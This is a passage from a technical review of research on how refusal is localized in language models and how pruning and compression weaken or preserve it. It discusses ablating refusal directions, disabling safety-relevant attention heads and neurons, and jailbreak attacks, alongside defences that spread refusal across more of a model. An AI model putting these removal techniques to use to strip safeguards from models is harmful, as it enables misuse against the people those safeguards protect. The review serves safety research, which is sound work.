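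The models, search method and training all differ from those in the earlier freezing test, so it is unclear which of them made protection work. The circuit also doesn't obviously separate refusal from ability more cleanly. By the same ratio of scores, Llama 2 7B kept 88% to 91% of its accuracy after losing 2% to 3% of its weights.

How a model learned to refuse also affects how separable its refusals are. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the set-difference procedure on models trained to refuse more robustly. Removing the "safety neurons" from these models reduced accuracy on harmless tasks much more than it did in the original models. A region that serves little besides refusal may therefore be a product of common training methods, and developers could train models that lack one.

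### Attention heads

Many parts of a model carry information about whether a request is harmful, but refusal need not depend on all of them. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B, and about half of these classifiers distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the best classifiers was less effective at reducing refusals while preserving ability than removing the isolated weights.

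In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's response to a harmful request changed when they disabled each attention head. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the most influential head for each request, which holds 0.006% of the parameters, raised average harmful compliance from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna 7B, another chat model, it rose from 27% to 55%. When they instead picked one head for a whole set of requests, the figure for Llama 2 reached 72%.

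These numbers don't necessarily mean that one head produces the refusals. Disabling the head had a larger effect when Zhou and colleagues blurred its attention than when they shrank its output. A head with blurred attention still sends output to the rest of the network, so some of the damage may come from a misleading signal rather than from the loss of the head's contribution.

Two later studies found that disabling attention heads had almost no effect on refusal in other models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that removing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusals fully intact, as did removing all the heads in any one layer. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that silencing up to 20 "safety heads" in versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma reversed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each.

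Refusals seem to be concentrated in a larger group of heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, report that removing dozens of heads made harmful answers much more common in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Qwen2. As they removed more heads from Qwen, it replied more often that it didn't understand the request, reaching 46% of cases at the most extreme setting. An automated judge of harm may count such a reply as safe even though the model is failing. They also showed that disabling heads at random during training can spread refusals over more of them.

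Some heads suppress refusals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) looked for these in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. Scaling down just 3% of the heads it identified brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. Losing components can therefore make a model safer, and compression's effect on safety will depend on which components it damages.

### Neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma from before and after safety training, and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. They then ran the version without safety training while copying in the safety-trained version's activations for the top 20,000 neurons, which are 3% to 6% of the total. This gave it more than 90% of the safety-trained version's safety, as scored by a separate model. Copying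 activations for the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

A small share of neurons can account for most of the effect of safety training. This is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the training could only rescale activations in the feed-forward layers, where these neurons are. The neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, though the two goals required different activations from them. This overlap is evidence against the idea that the neurons serve refusal and little else. It also means that ordinary calibration data may well protect them from pruning, although their settings could still shift.

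*Tripwire* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier searches for safety neurons don't separate neurons specific to safety from neurons that are important in general, and don't control how many they select by mistake.

Results on newer models conflict. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report that individual neurons can gate refusals in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. But *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that after the 50 neurons ranked most important for safety in Qwen3-4B were removed, the model changed only how it phrased its answers and still produced no harmful content. Overriding a behavior through one neuron also doesn't show that the behavior normally depends on that neuron alone.

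### A single direction

The strongest evidence that something in a model serves refusal and little else comes from activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found a direction along which the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ. Removing this direction made the models answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

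They checked the answers both by looking for refusal phrases and by using a separate model that detects harmful content, so this result is less vulnerable to the gibberish problem. In the largest model from each of the five families, accuracy on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 points. But all five lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

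Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it may represent something like harm or danger. The largest Llama 2 model could also still refuse without the direction. With it removed, the model complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when given no safety instructions, but only 4.4% when its default safety instructions accompanied each request.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including declining a request because it is incomplete or beyond the model's capabilities. Each kind had its own direction, though the directions overlapped. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, including mistaken ones (over-refusal). But models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that should be refused for other reasons, so those kinds of refusal partly depend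 on something else.

*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two 2025 studies that further complicate the answer. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar separation between refusal and moral judgment. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, lowered its refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero, but its score on judging whether actions are right or wrong stayed almost the same (0.73 and 0.75). This shows that a model can stop refusing and still tell right from wrong, although the low starting rate makes this a weaker test of refusal than it might seem.

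The direction also exists in newer models, with exceptions. Kazemi and colleagues found that removing it from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models they tested lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by an average of only 0.3 points. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared recent releases, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, with older models from the same families. After refusal directions were removed, the newer models retained between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found no single direction that accounted for refusal in the models it studied. All these studies used models with public weights, so they don't show how the leading closed models implement refusals.

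No single weight holds a direction, so pruning can't remove it by deleting one part. But Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much activations vary along different directions, and the refusal direction in OLMo-3 was in the lowest tenth. Losing a signal that varies so little would add little to the squared output error that many pruning and quantization methods minimize. If activations also vary little along the refusal direction in other models, minimizing this error would do little to preserve it.

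## Is there one fixed safety region, or does each test set find its own?

Wei and colleagues used one collection of harmful requests to locate the weights behind Llama 2's refusals. Developers who want to protect such weights during compression need them to matter for other harmful requests too, including kinds not in that collection. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether different collections lead to the same parts of a model.

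Three criteria have been proposed for a real safety region. *Reliability* means changing the region changes how the model answers harmful requests. *Locality* means changing it leaves other abilities alone. *Convergent identifiability* means a search finds the same region whichever harmful requests it uses. Earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergence.

### Ten sets of requests

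Li and colleagues repeated four published search methods. The first scores individual weights with SNIP or Wanda, as Wei and colleagues did. SafeNeuron selects the neurons whose removal most changes the model's internal state and keeps those that qualify on every harmful request in the set. NLSR adds a small group of LoRA weights, trains them to make the model safer, and then selects the largest. SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers.

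Each method ran on ten sets of harmful requests. One set came from the study that introduced the method, and the other nine were samples from a large public collection. Li and colleagues then measured how far the ten resulting regions agreed:

overlap = (parts that are in all ten regions) ÷ (parts that are in at least one)

They measured it again after subtracting whatever the same method selected for ordinary instructions. The ranges below cover three or four models per method, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For SNIP and Wanda, the ranges also cover cutoffs from the top 1% to the top 9% of weights.

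| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Layers | No region found | No region found |

NLSR's range is wide because its ten regions in a Mistral model barely overlapped (0.01), while those in a Llama and a Qwen model scored 0.39 and 0.45. Part of the disagreement may arise because LoRA stores a change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so two training runs could change the model in nearly the same way and still share few individual numbers.

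SafeLayer first finds the layers where activations for harmful and ordinary questions begin to diverge. This step worked, and all ten sets gave about the same middle layers. The method then sets exact boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how many harmless questions the model refuses. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original counts. The original code was unavailable, so they had to build their own refusal test, but their automated judge agreed closely with a human rater. The boundary also moved when they used other sets of harmless questions. In Llama 2, the count peaked with the upper boundary at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, and a single set could produce several peaks.

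### How much agreement is an overlap of 0.29?

Li and colleagues call these overlaps low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't find a stable region. But overlap shrinks quickly as more sets are compared, even when the sets are similar. Suppose each of ten regions contains 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 appear in no other region. Together the regions contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 different weights, so the overlap is 80 ÷ 280, or 0.29, which is the same as SNIP's score on Llama 2 7B with the top 1% of weights.

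The same score can also come from a smaller shared core. A weight outside the core can belong to at most nine of the ten regions, and the more regions it belongs to, the fewer different weights there are in total. If all regions are the same size and a share c of each belongs to the common core, then:

c ÷ (10 − 9c) ≤ overlap ≤ 9c ÷ (10 − c)

An overlap of 0.29 is therefore consistent with a core of anywhere from 31% to 80% of each region. A core of 31% requires nearly every weight outside the core to appear in nine of the ten regions. Across the whole range, the regions are more alike than the score suggests, because pairs of regions share on average at least two-thirds of their weights. Wanda's highest score, 0.72, implies a core of 74% to 96%.

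These overlaps are far above chance. Two random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have an expected overlap of about 0.005. For ten random selections, the expected overlap is about 10⁻¹⁹, so in a model with 7 billion weights, there would almost certainly be no weight that appears in all ten.

Agreement between datasets can easily exceed chance, though, because SNIP and Wanda both multiply by a weight's size when scoring it. That size is the same for every dataset, so large weights tend to rank high whatever the text is about. Running the same search on ten sets of ordinary instructions would give a more informative comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of the agreement has to do with safety.

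The drop after subtraction suggests that much of the agreement comes from weights that ordinary instructions also need. But subtraction also lowers the score mechanically, because it removes the same weights from every region, and many of those weights are in the shared core. If ordinary instructions need 40 of the 80 shared weights in the example, 40 shared and 20 unshared weights remain in each region. The overlap falls to 40 ÷ 240, or 0.17, even though two-thirds of each remaining region is still common to all ten. The measured scores for Llama 2 7B at the same cutoff were 0.17 to 0.20. These models could therefore have a stable core that serves refusals and little else, or a much smaller one.

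There is better evidence that the choice of requests matters. Li and colleagues added the ten sets one at a time while applying SafeNeuron to Llama 3 8B. The overlap after subtraction fell by just 3.3% when the last set added was one of the nine samples from the public collection, but by 23.7% when it was the set from the original study, which had a slightly different mix of topics. Nine of the ten sets share a source, so the overlap might be even smaller with sets from ten independent sources.

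Other test sets each contained a single kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. With SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two sets were in meaning, the more their regions overlapped (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). These correlations come from only ten pairs of sets, and some of the SNIP ones were not statistically significant. With SafeNeuron, the correlations were weak, at 0.12 to 0.28. A developer who protected only the weights that SNIP found using drug requests might leave out some that matter for cybercrime.

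Overlap is an indirect measure, because two regions could differ in half their weights and deleting either might still end the same refusals. A direct test would be to delete the region found with one test set and count refusals on another. Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and refusals to future work.

### The same problem in ordinary tasks

Unstable regions also occur outside safety. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for the parts behind six ordinary tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each example, they selected the top-scoring 10% of parts and defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

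The results depended on the size of the parts. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the same ones recurred across a task's examples, and a median of 88.6% of the parts selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. But these parts were mostly not specific to the task, since removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, that difference rose to 29.4 points, so the circuits were much more specific to their tasks. However, the same neurons rarely recurred, and only 3.9% of those selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit.

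The same trade-off may apply to safety regions, although the numbers aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues combined at least 100 requests in every set, which evens out differences between individual examples.

The scoring method also affects which parts are found. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of heads and blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A published list of "safety-critical" parts may therefore depend as much on the search method as on the model.

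### Do refusals have a subspace of their own?

A region's directions could also stay the same as a set even if the individual weights vary. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a safety subspace, meaning a group of directions and all their combinations, in five Llama and Qwen models. Their candidate was the set of strongest directions in the weight change that turns a base model into its safety-trained version.

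They then trained the safe model further, either on math problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each new weight change Δ fell inside the candidate subspace:

share inside = ‖PΔ‖² ÷ ‖Δ‖²

PΔ is the part of the weight change that lies in the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, PΔ should make up a larger share of the change in harmful training than in math training. The two shares were about equal, and no higher than for random subspaces of the same size.

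The candidate directions seemed more effective than random ones for both math training and harmful training. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the change inside the candidate subspace, math training improved math more, and harmful training made the model more harmful, than when they used a random subspace. The advantage could be small. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 with the strongest 75% of directions and about 3.55 with random ones.

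A more realistic test mixed 20% harmful examples into the math data and removed the candidate safety directions from the resulting weight change. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced math accuracy faster. Filtering out the candidate directions therefore did not selectively remove the harmful behavior.

Activations showed a similar lack of separation. In some cases, the main directions of variation for two sets of harmful prompts had less in common with each other than with those for math problems.

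This result and the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The comparison covers the directions along which activations vary most. If two sets of prompts each needed 100 directions and had 99 in common, their overlap would be 0.99, and the remaining direction could still control refusals. In OLMo-3, activations vary little along the refusal direction, so this kind of comparison could easily miss it.

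The weight experiments have a similar limit. They test the strongest directions of safety training without first subtracting what ordinary tasks need. Wei and colleagues' control experiment on weights also skipped that subtraction. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are evidence against defenses that protect the main directions of safety training, but weaker evidence about whether a small safety region remains after the subtraction.

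### Contributing to refusal without being necessary

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether pruning the parts that seem to matter for safety does more harm than pruning others. They used LLaVA 1.6 13B, a model that answers questions about images. To identify those parts, they ran the model on harmful inputs, replaced one part's activations with those from a matching harmless input, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for words like "Sorry" over words like "Sure". They tested the attention block and feed-forward block of every layer, plus the projector, which passes image information to the language model.

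They ranked the 81 parts by this effect, labeled the top 30 safety-critical, and pruned half the weights inside them. For comparison, they did the same to ten random selections of 30 parts.

| Where half the weights were pruned | Genuine refusals | Incoherent answers | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| The projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 30 "safety-critical" parts | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
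| 30 random parts (average) | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The 51 other parts | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |

Pruning the safety-critical parts did no more damage than pruning random ones. The projector ranked first among these parts, but pruning it alone caused a drop of only about three points. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model is spread along a pathway through the middle layers and tolerates selective damage.

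However, this test has three weaknesses. Wanda keeps the higher-scoring half of the weights, so the 30 parts were damaged but still present. A random selection of 30 of the 81 parts includes, on average, about 11 of the safety-critical ones, which makes the two conditions more alike. The original model also refused only 39% of the harmful inputs, so its refusal rate had limited room to fall.

The result also illustrates that a component can contribute to a behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of two attention heads produces a warning signal. Deleting either head alone changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant in an ablation test that deletes heads one at a time, even though deleting both ends the refusals. Replacing one head's activations can show that it influences refusals, but not whether the model would still refuse without it.

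This kind of redundancy would explain several findings. Removing single heads often has no effect on refusals, while removing dozens does. Different sets of requests may identify different regions because the model reaches the same refusal by different routes. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over when developers freeze a region, which would help explain why freezing failed to preserve refusals in Llama 2.

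Redundancy can protect a behavior during compression or make it easier to lose. If pruning removed half of all heads at random, a model with two interchangeable heads would lose both about a quarter of the time, and a model with ten would lose all ten about once in 1,000 times. But pruning methods choose what to remove using importance scores, which measure one part at a time. Each redundant part can score low because the others are there, and the method may then delete them all.

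### Training refusal into more of the model

Which components control refusal also depends on training, and developers can try to spread that control across more of them. To do this, Huang and colleagues trained models on refusals to 256 harmful instructions while randomly disabling attention heads. Each head had a 50% chance of being disabled, so the model could not rely on a few particular heads. They left all heads on for ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

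After retraining, harmful answers increased much more slowly as heads were removed from the four models, two Llama and two Qwen. The models also became far more resistant to manipulated prompts. Under one strong attack, the original models gave harmful answers in every case and the retrained ones in 0% to 4%. Qwen2 remained the most vulnerable, giving harmful answers in 21% of cases under another attack.

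Retraining had modest side effects. The largest drop on any of seven ability tests was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on science questions. Over-refusal rose by 2 points in Llama 2 and stayed level or fell in the other three models. These figures compare the retrained models with the originals, so some of the gain may come from the additional safety training rather than from disabling heads.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) addresses that question with a control. Its method ranks neurons by how differently they respond to pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts. It then prunes the top-ranked neurons in stages during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. At the end, it restores all the pruned neurons, leaving the model with both the old and new ways of refusing.

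The table shows results before and after this training. The first two columns of results use a score from 0 (refusals or useless answers) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful answers). The last column shows average harmful compliance across ten ways of rewording requests, such as citing an expert.

| Model | After an attack prunes safety neurons | After removal of the refusal direction | With reworded requests |
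|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The attack in the first column searches for safety neurons again in the retrained model, so the gain isn't just due to the attacker using an outdated list. Tripling the number of pruning rounds raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

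As a control, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gave Gemma the same training without pruning any neurons. This lowered its score under the neuron attack from 0.71 to 0.52, and pruning random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50. The full method, which prunes the safety neurons gradually, lowered it to 0.23. About 40% of that improvement therefore came from the extra training, and most of the rest came from forcing the model to refuse without its original safety neurons. Pruning those neurons all at the start was less effective, lowering the score only to 0.38.

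The method changed accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by between −3.7 and +3.0 points, and raised TruthfulQA scores by 9 to 14 points. Over-refusal rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and did not rise in the other models. The over-refusal test used only 100 harmless prompts, and the training data included 150 others from the same benchmark, so over-refusal could be higher on less familiar prompts.

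Both studies measured resistance to deliberate attacks, not to ordinary compression. If the new refusal mechanisms are also inactive on ordinary text, pruning for compression could still remove them along with the old ones.

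## Does pruning take away refusals before it takes away ability?

Pruning for compression removes the components that score lowest on ordinary text, so a model may lose its refusals before its abilities, after them or at the same time. If refusals disappear first, a developer who stops pruning when test scores start to fall already has an unsafe model, whereas if ability declines first, the falling scores serve as a warning. Finding out which happens requires measuring refusal rate and ability on the same model at the same sparsity.

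*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) reported that pruning half of a model's weights significantly degraded its trustworthiness, a broad measure that also covers ethics and fairness. Later studies allow a separate look at refusals.

### Removing half of the single weights

Von Rad and colleagues pruned two chat models with Wanda and with SparseGPT, which also adjusts the weights it keeps. All the pruned models in the table lost half their weights. In the rows marked 2:4, the method removed exactly two weights from every group of four, a pattern that graphics chips can use to run the model faster. The figures are percentages, and guessing would score 25 on MMLU.

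| Model | Pruning | Knowledge (MMLU) | Math problems (GSM8K) | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 61.4 | 76.8 | 87.0 |
| | Wanda | 40.6 | 19.5 | 77.9 |
| | SparseGPT | 48.3 | 36.9 | 80.1 |
| | Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6 | 4.4 | 59.5 |
| | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3 | 9.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 71.8 | 86.7 | 91.0 |
| | Wanda | 67.0 | 75.8 | 85.9 |
| | SparseGPT | 66.7 | 74.9 | 81.9 |
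| | Wanda, 2:4 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 83.8 |
| | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 55.6 | 41.9 | 79.4 |

Wanda pruning damaged Llama's math ability long before its refusals, and a math test would have revealed the damage. The pruned model solved only a quarter as many math problems as before and lost more than half of its MMLU accuracy above guessing, but it still handled 78% of harmful requests safely.

Qwen is closer to the case that worries safety researchers. SparseGPT lowered its MMLU score by only five points but doubled the share of harmful requests it handled unsafely, from 9% to 18%. Its math score also fell by 12 points, so a developer would have missed the problem only if they relied on knowledge tests, as many compression papers do.

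The last column may overstate the safety of the most damaged models. A classifier labeled each response as harmful or safe, and it may have labeled incoherent answers as safe. This makes it hard to interpret Llama's scores of 60% to 68% after 2:4 pruning, when the model scored barely above chance on MMLU.

Von Rad and colleagues also combine this test with two others into an overall safety score. After Wanda pruning, Llama's score was 101% of its original and Qwen's was 77%. Almost all of Qwen's drop comes from a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, where its score fell from 87% to 35%. But 13 of the paper's 19 jailbreak scores match a score from the test of harmful requests to two decimal places, so some of them are probably copying errors. The judge for the jailbreak test also agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled answers. The paper's finding of no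 correlation between safety and retained performance (−0.04 across 17 compressed models) depends partly on these jailbreak scores.

### Plain requests and attacks

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that Wanda pruning weakens a model's resistance to attacks more than its refusal of plain harmful requests. They removed half the weights of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, calibrating on ordinary instructions. Llama 2's compliance with plain harmful requests rose only from 16% to 17%, but its compliance rose from 9% to 24% when an attacker added an optimized string of text. The plain requests lacked the model's usual chat formatting, which may explain their higher starting figure. In Llama 3, compliance rose from 1% to 4% on plain requests and from 1% to 13% under attack.

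Magnitude pruning was much worse than Wanda. It raised Llama 2's compliance with plain requests to 60%, but it also left the model about eight points less accurate on five ability tests than Wanda did. Some of the answers counted as compliance may be nonsense, since any answer without a refusal phrase was counted.

Chhabra and Khalili found that calibrating Wanda on harmful requests paired with refusals, instead of ordinary text, reduced compliance under attack from 24% to 13% in Llama 2 and from 13% to 4% in Llama 3. It also lowered mean accuracy by 1.7 points in Llama 2 and 0.3 points in Llama 3. This supports the idea that pruning damages refusals partly because the usual calibration sets contain so few of them. However, the calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the protection might be weaker for other kinds of harm.

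Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of refusals to a shift in the refusal direction, but their data fit this explanation poorly. A single direction still controlled refusal in the pruned models, though it had often moved. In both Llama 2 and Llama 3, it moved further in the version calibrated on refusals, which resisted attacks better. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) was 0.54 after ordinary calibration and 0.35 after calibration on refusals. In Llama 3, it was 0.90 and 0.73.

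Their repair is still useful. It slightly strengthens one layer's output along the original refusal direction, without retraining. In the Llama 2 model calibrated on ordinary instructions, this cut compliance under attack from 24% to about 14% and changed accuracy by no more than a point on any of the five tests.

### Removing channels

Pruning scattered weights saves little time on most hardware, so developers often remove whole channels instead. A channel is one input to a weight matrix, and deleting it removes a column of weights. In the second half of a feed-forward layer, each channel corresponds to one neuron.

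Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried to protect refusals during this kind of pruning. They started from an existing method that chooses which channels to skip afresh for each batch of prompts. It first runs a small sample of the batch a few layers ahead to see which channels are active. Patel and colleagues compare that pattern of activity, p, with stored patterns from harmful and from safe prompts, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

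KL(p, q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c), summed over channels c

The divergence is zero when the patterns match and grows as they differ. If the batch looks more like the harmful prompts, the method reserves a share of the channels that are most active on harmful prompts and fills the remaining places by ordinary importance. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which would protect those channels on safe prompts, but its description makes the intention clear.)

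With 30% of channels removed from the pruned layers, Llama 2 7B chose correctly between refusing and answering 74.1% of the time with this protection. Without it, the paper reports 57.5% in its text and 62.4% in its results table. In Qwen2.5 14B, protection raised the score from 82.0% to 85.8%. The unpruned models score 100% by definition, so the losses are large even with protection. Even at a pruning ratio of 15%, unprotected Llama 2 scored 70.2%.

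Channel pruning therefore seems to harm refusals at a lower sparsity than removing single weights does, although the prompts here were jailbreak-style, which makes them harder than plain requests. Patel and colleagues measured refusals, toxicity and the amount of computation, but not general ability, so their results don't show whether ability would have fallen first.

### Removing whole layers

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured both refusals and ability. They removed whole blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, from four small chat models. They chose the blocks that least changed the activations passing through them. A sixth of the examples used for that choice came from a safety set, so the calibration data, unlike most, included harmful requests.

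The table shows how much of each original score remained after pruning. The knowledge and safety figures count only performance above chance. The safety score averages the share of 100 unsafe prompts the model refused and the share of 100 harmless prompts it answered, so a model that refused every prompt, or none, would score 50%, which is chance.

| Model | Blocks removed | Function calling | Math | Instruction following | Knowledge | Safety |
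|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 7% | 43% | −5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 24% | 37% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 6% | 33% | 68% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 2% | 66% | 9% | 64% |

Math and function calling (producing correct commands for other software) collapsed in every model, and safety lasted longer than both. Safety fell much further than knowledge only in SmolLM2, so that is the only model where checking knowledge alone could have badly misled a developer.

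Refusals still fell, from 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts in the four original models to 29% to 51% in the pruned ones. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and did not check whether the other answers were harmful. Models this damaged may often have produced nothing usable.

### What retraining brings back

Developers usually train a pruned model briefly to repair it. Dhoka and colleagues, who call this healing, used one million tokens, divided equally among general instructions and five skills, including math and safety. The original model wrote the target answers. Healing restored safety scores to 96–104% of their original values in all four models, but math scores to only 15–38%. With 4.48 million tokens, math reached 29–58%. The training data and tests covered the same narrow skills, so recovery may be weaker on other tasks.

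However, the safety score can hide a large change. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of harmless ones. After healing on the equal mixture, it still refused 59% of harmless prompts. Dhoka and colleagues also tested an algorithm that chose the mixture, and for Qwen it included no safety data. The model healed on that mixture refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but only 50% of unsafe ones. Its safety score was still 99% of the original because the gain on harmless prompts offset the loss on unsafe ones.

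Both rates tend to fall together if a model refuses whenever some internal signal of danger passes a threshold. Training on helpful answers raises the threshold, and the model then refuses less of everything. A standard calculation from signal detection theory estimates how much of the change this explains. Assume that the signal follows a bell curve for each kind of prompt, with the same spread, and let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. The distance between the two curves is:

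separation = z(share of unsafe prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

For the original Qwen model, this is z(0.97) − z(0.51), or about 1.86. If healing had only raised the threshold until the model refused 6% of harmless prompts, it would still have refused about 62% of unsafe ones, but it refused 50%. By this estimate, about three-quarters of the lost refusals came from the higher threshold, and the rest were lost because the model became worse at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones. This split is rough because there were only 100 prompts of each kind.

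### Why light pruning can strengthen refusals

These results all involve heavy damage, but lighter pruning sometimes makes a model refuse more often. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) applied Wanda to the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models and tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak templates. Llama 2 refused more often as they removed up to 20% of its attention weights, or about 6% of the whole model. At 30% it refused less often than the original. Vicuna also improved, but Mistral, which refused least to begin with, did not.

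*Compressed but Compromised*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports a similar pattern. Removing 10% to 30% of a model's weights, or quantizing them to as few as four bits, made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, but stronger compression made it more vulnerable.

A model pruned to 20% sparsity probably still understands jailbreaks well enough to fall for them, so lost comprehension is unlikely to explain its greater resistance. Llama 2's MMLU score fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its math score from 19.7% to 18.2%. Hasan and colleagues also counted irrelevant or inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks, so confusion would have made the pruned model look less safe. Lost comprehension matters more at high sparsity. In the vision-language model that Elluru and colleagues studied, pruning half the weights reduced harmful compliance only because 22% of the answers became incoherent.

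Light pruning might instead lower the threshold for refusing, and the model would then also turn down more harmless requests. The ability tests that Hasan and colleagues used were not designed to detect this, so their results can't rule it out.

They argue that the gain is real because, in their analysis, the pruned Llama 2's attention to the distracting story around a harmful request fell, and the model assigned lower probability to the artificial wording of jailbreaks. But the gains on their other tests were slight. With a standard set of harmful requests in the same templates, refusals rose from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720. An attack that optimizes a string of text succeeded on four of ten requests before pruning, none at 30% sparsity, and four again at 40%, but ten requests are too few to tell such a change from chance.

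### Removing the parts behind harmful answers

Pruning can make a model much safer when researchers aim it at harmful answers. Wei and colleagues ended most of Llama 2's refusals by removing 2% to 3% of its weights. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, did the reverse in Mistral 7B, removing about 3% of the parameters to end most of its unsafe answers. They computed a Wanda score for each weight while the model wrote unsafe responses and another while it wrote safe ones, and divided the first by the second:

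score = (Wanda score on unsafe responses) ÷ (Wanda score on safe responses)

The weight's size almost cancels out of this ratio, so the score mainly reflects how much more active the weight's input is during unsafe responses. Si and colleagues then pruned one part of the network at a time, recomputed the scores after each step, and tested several pruning sequences to find the best.

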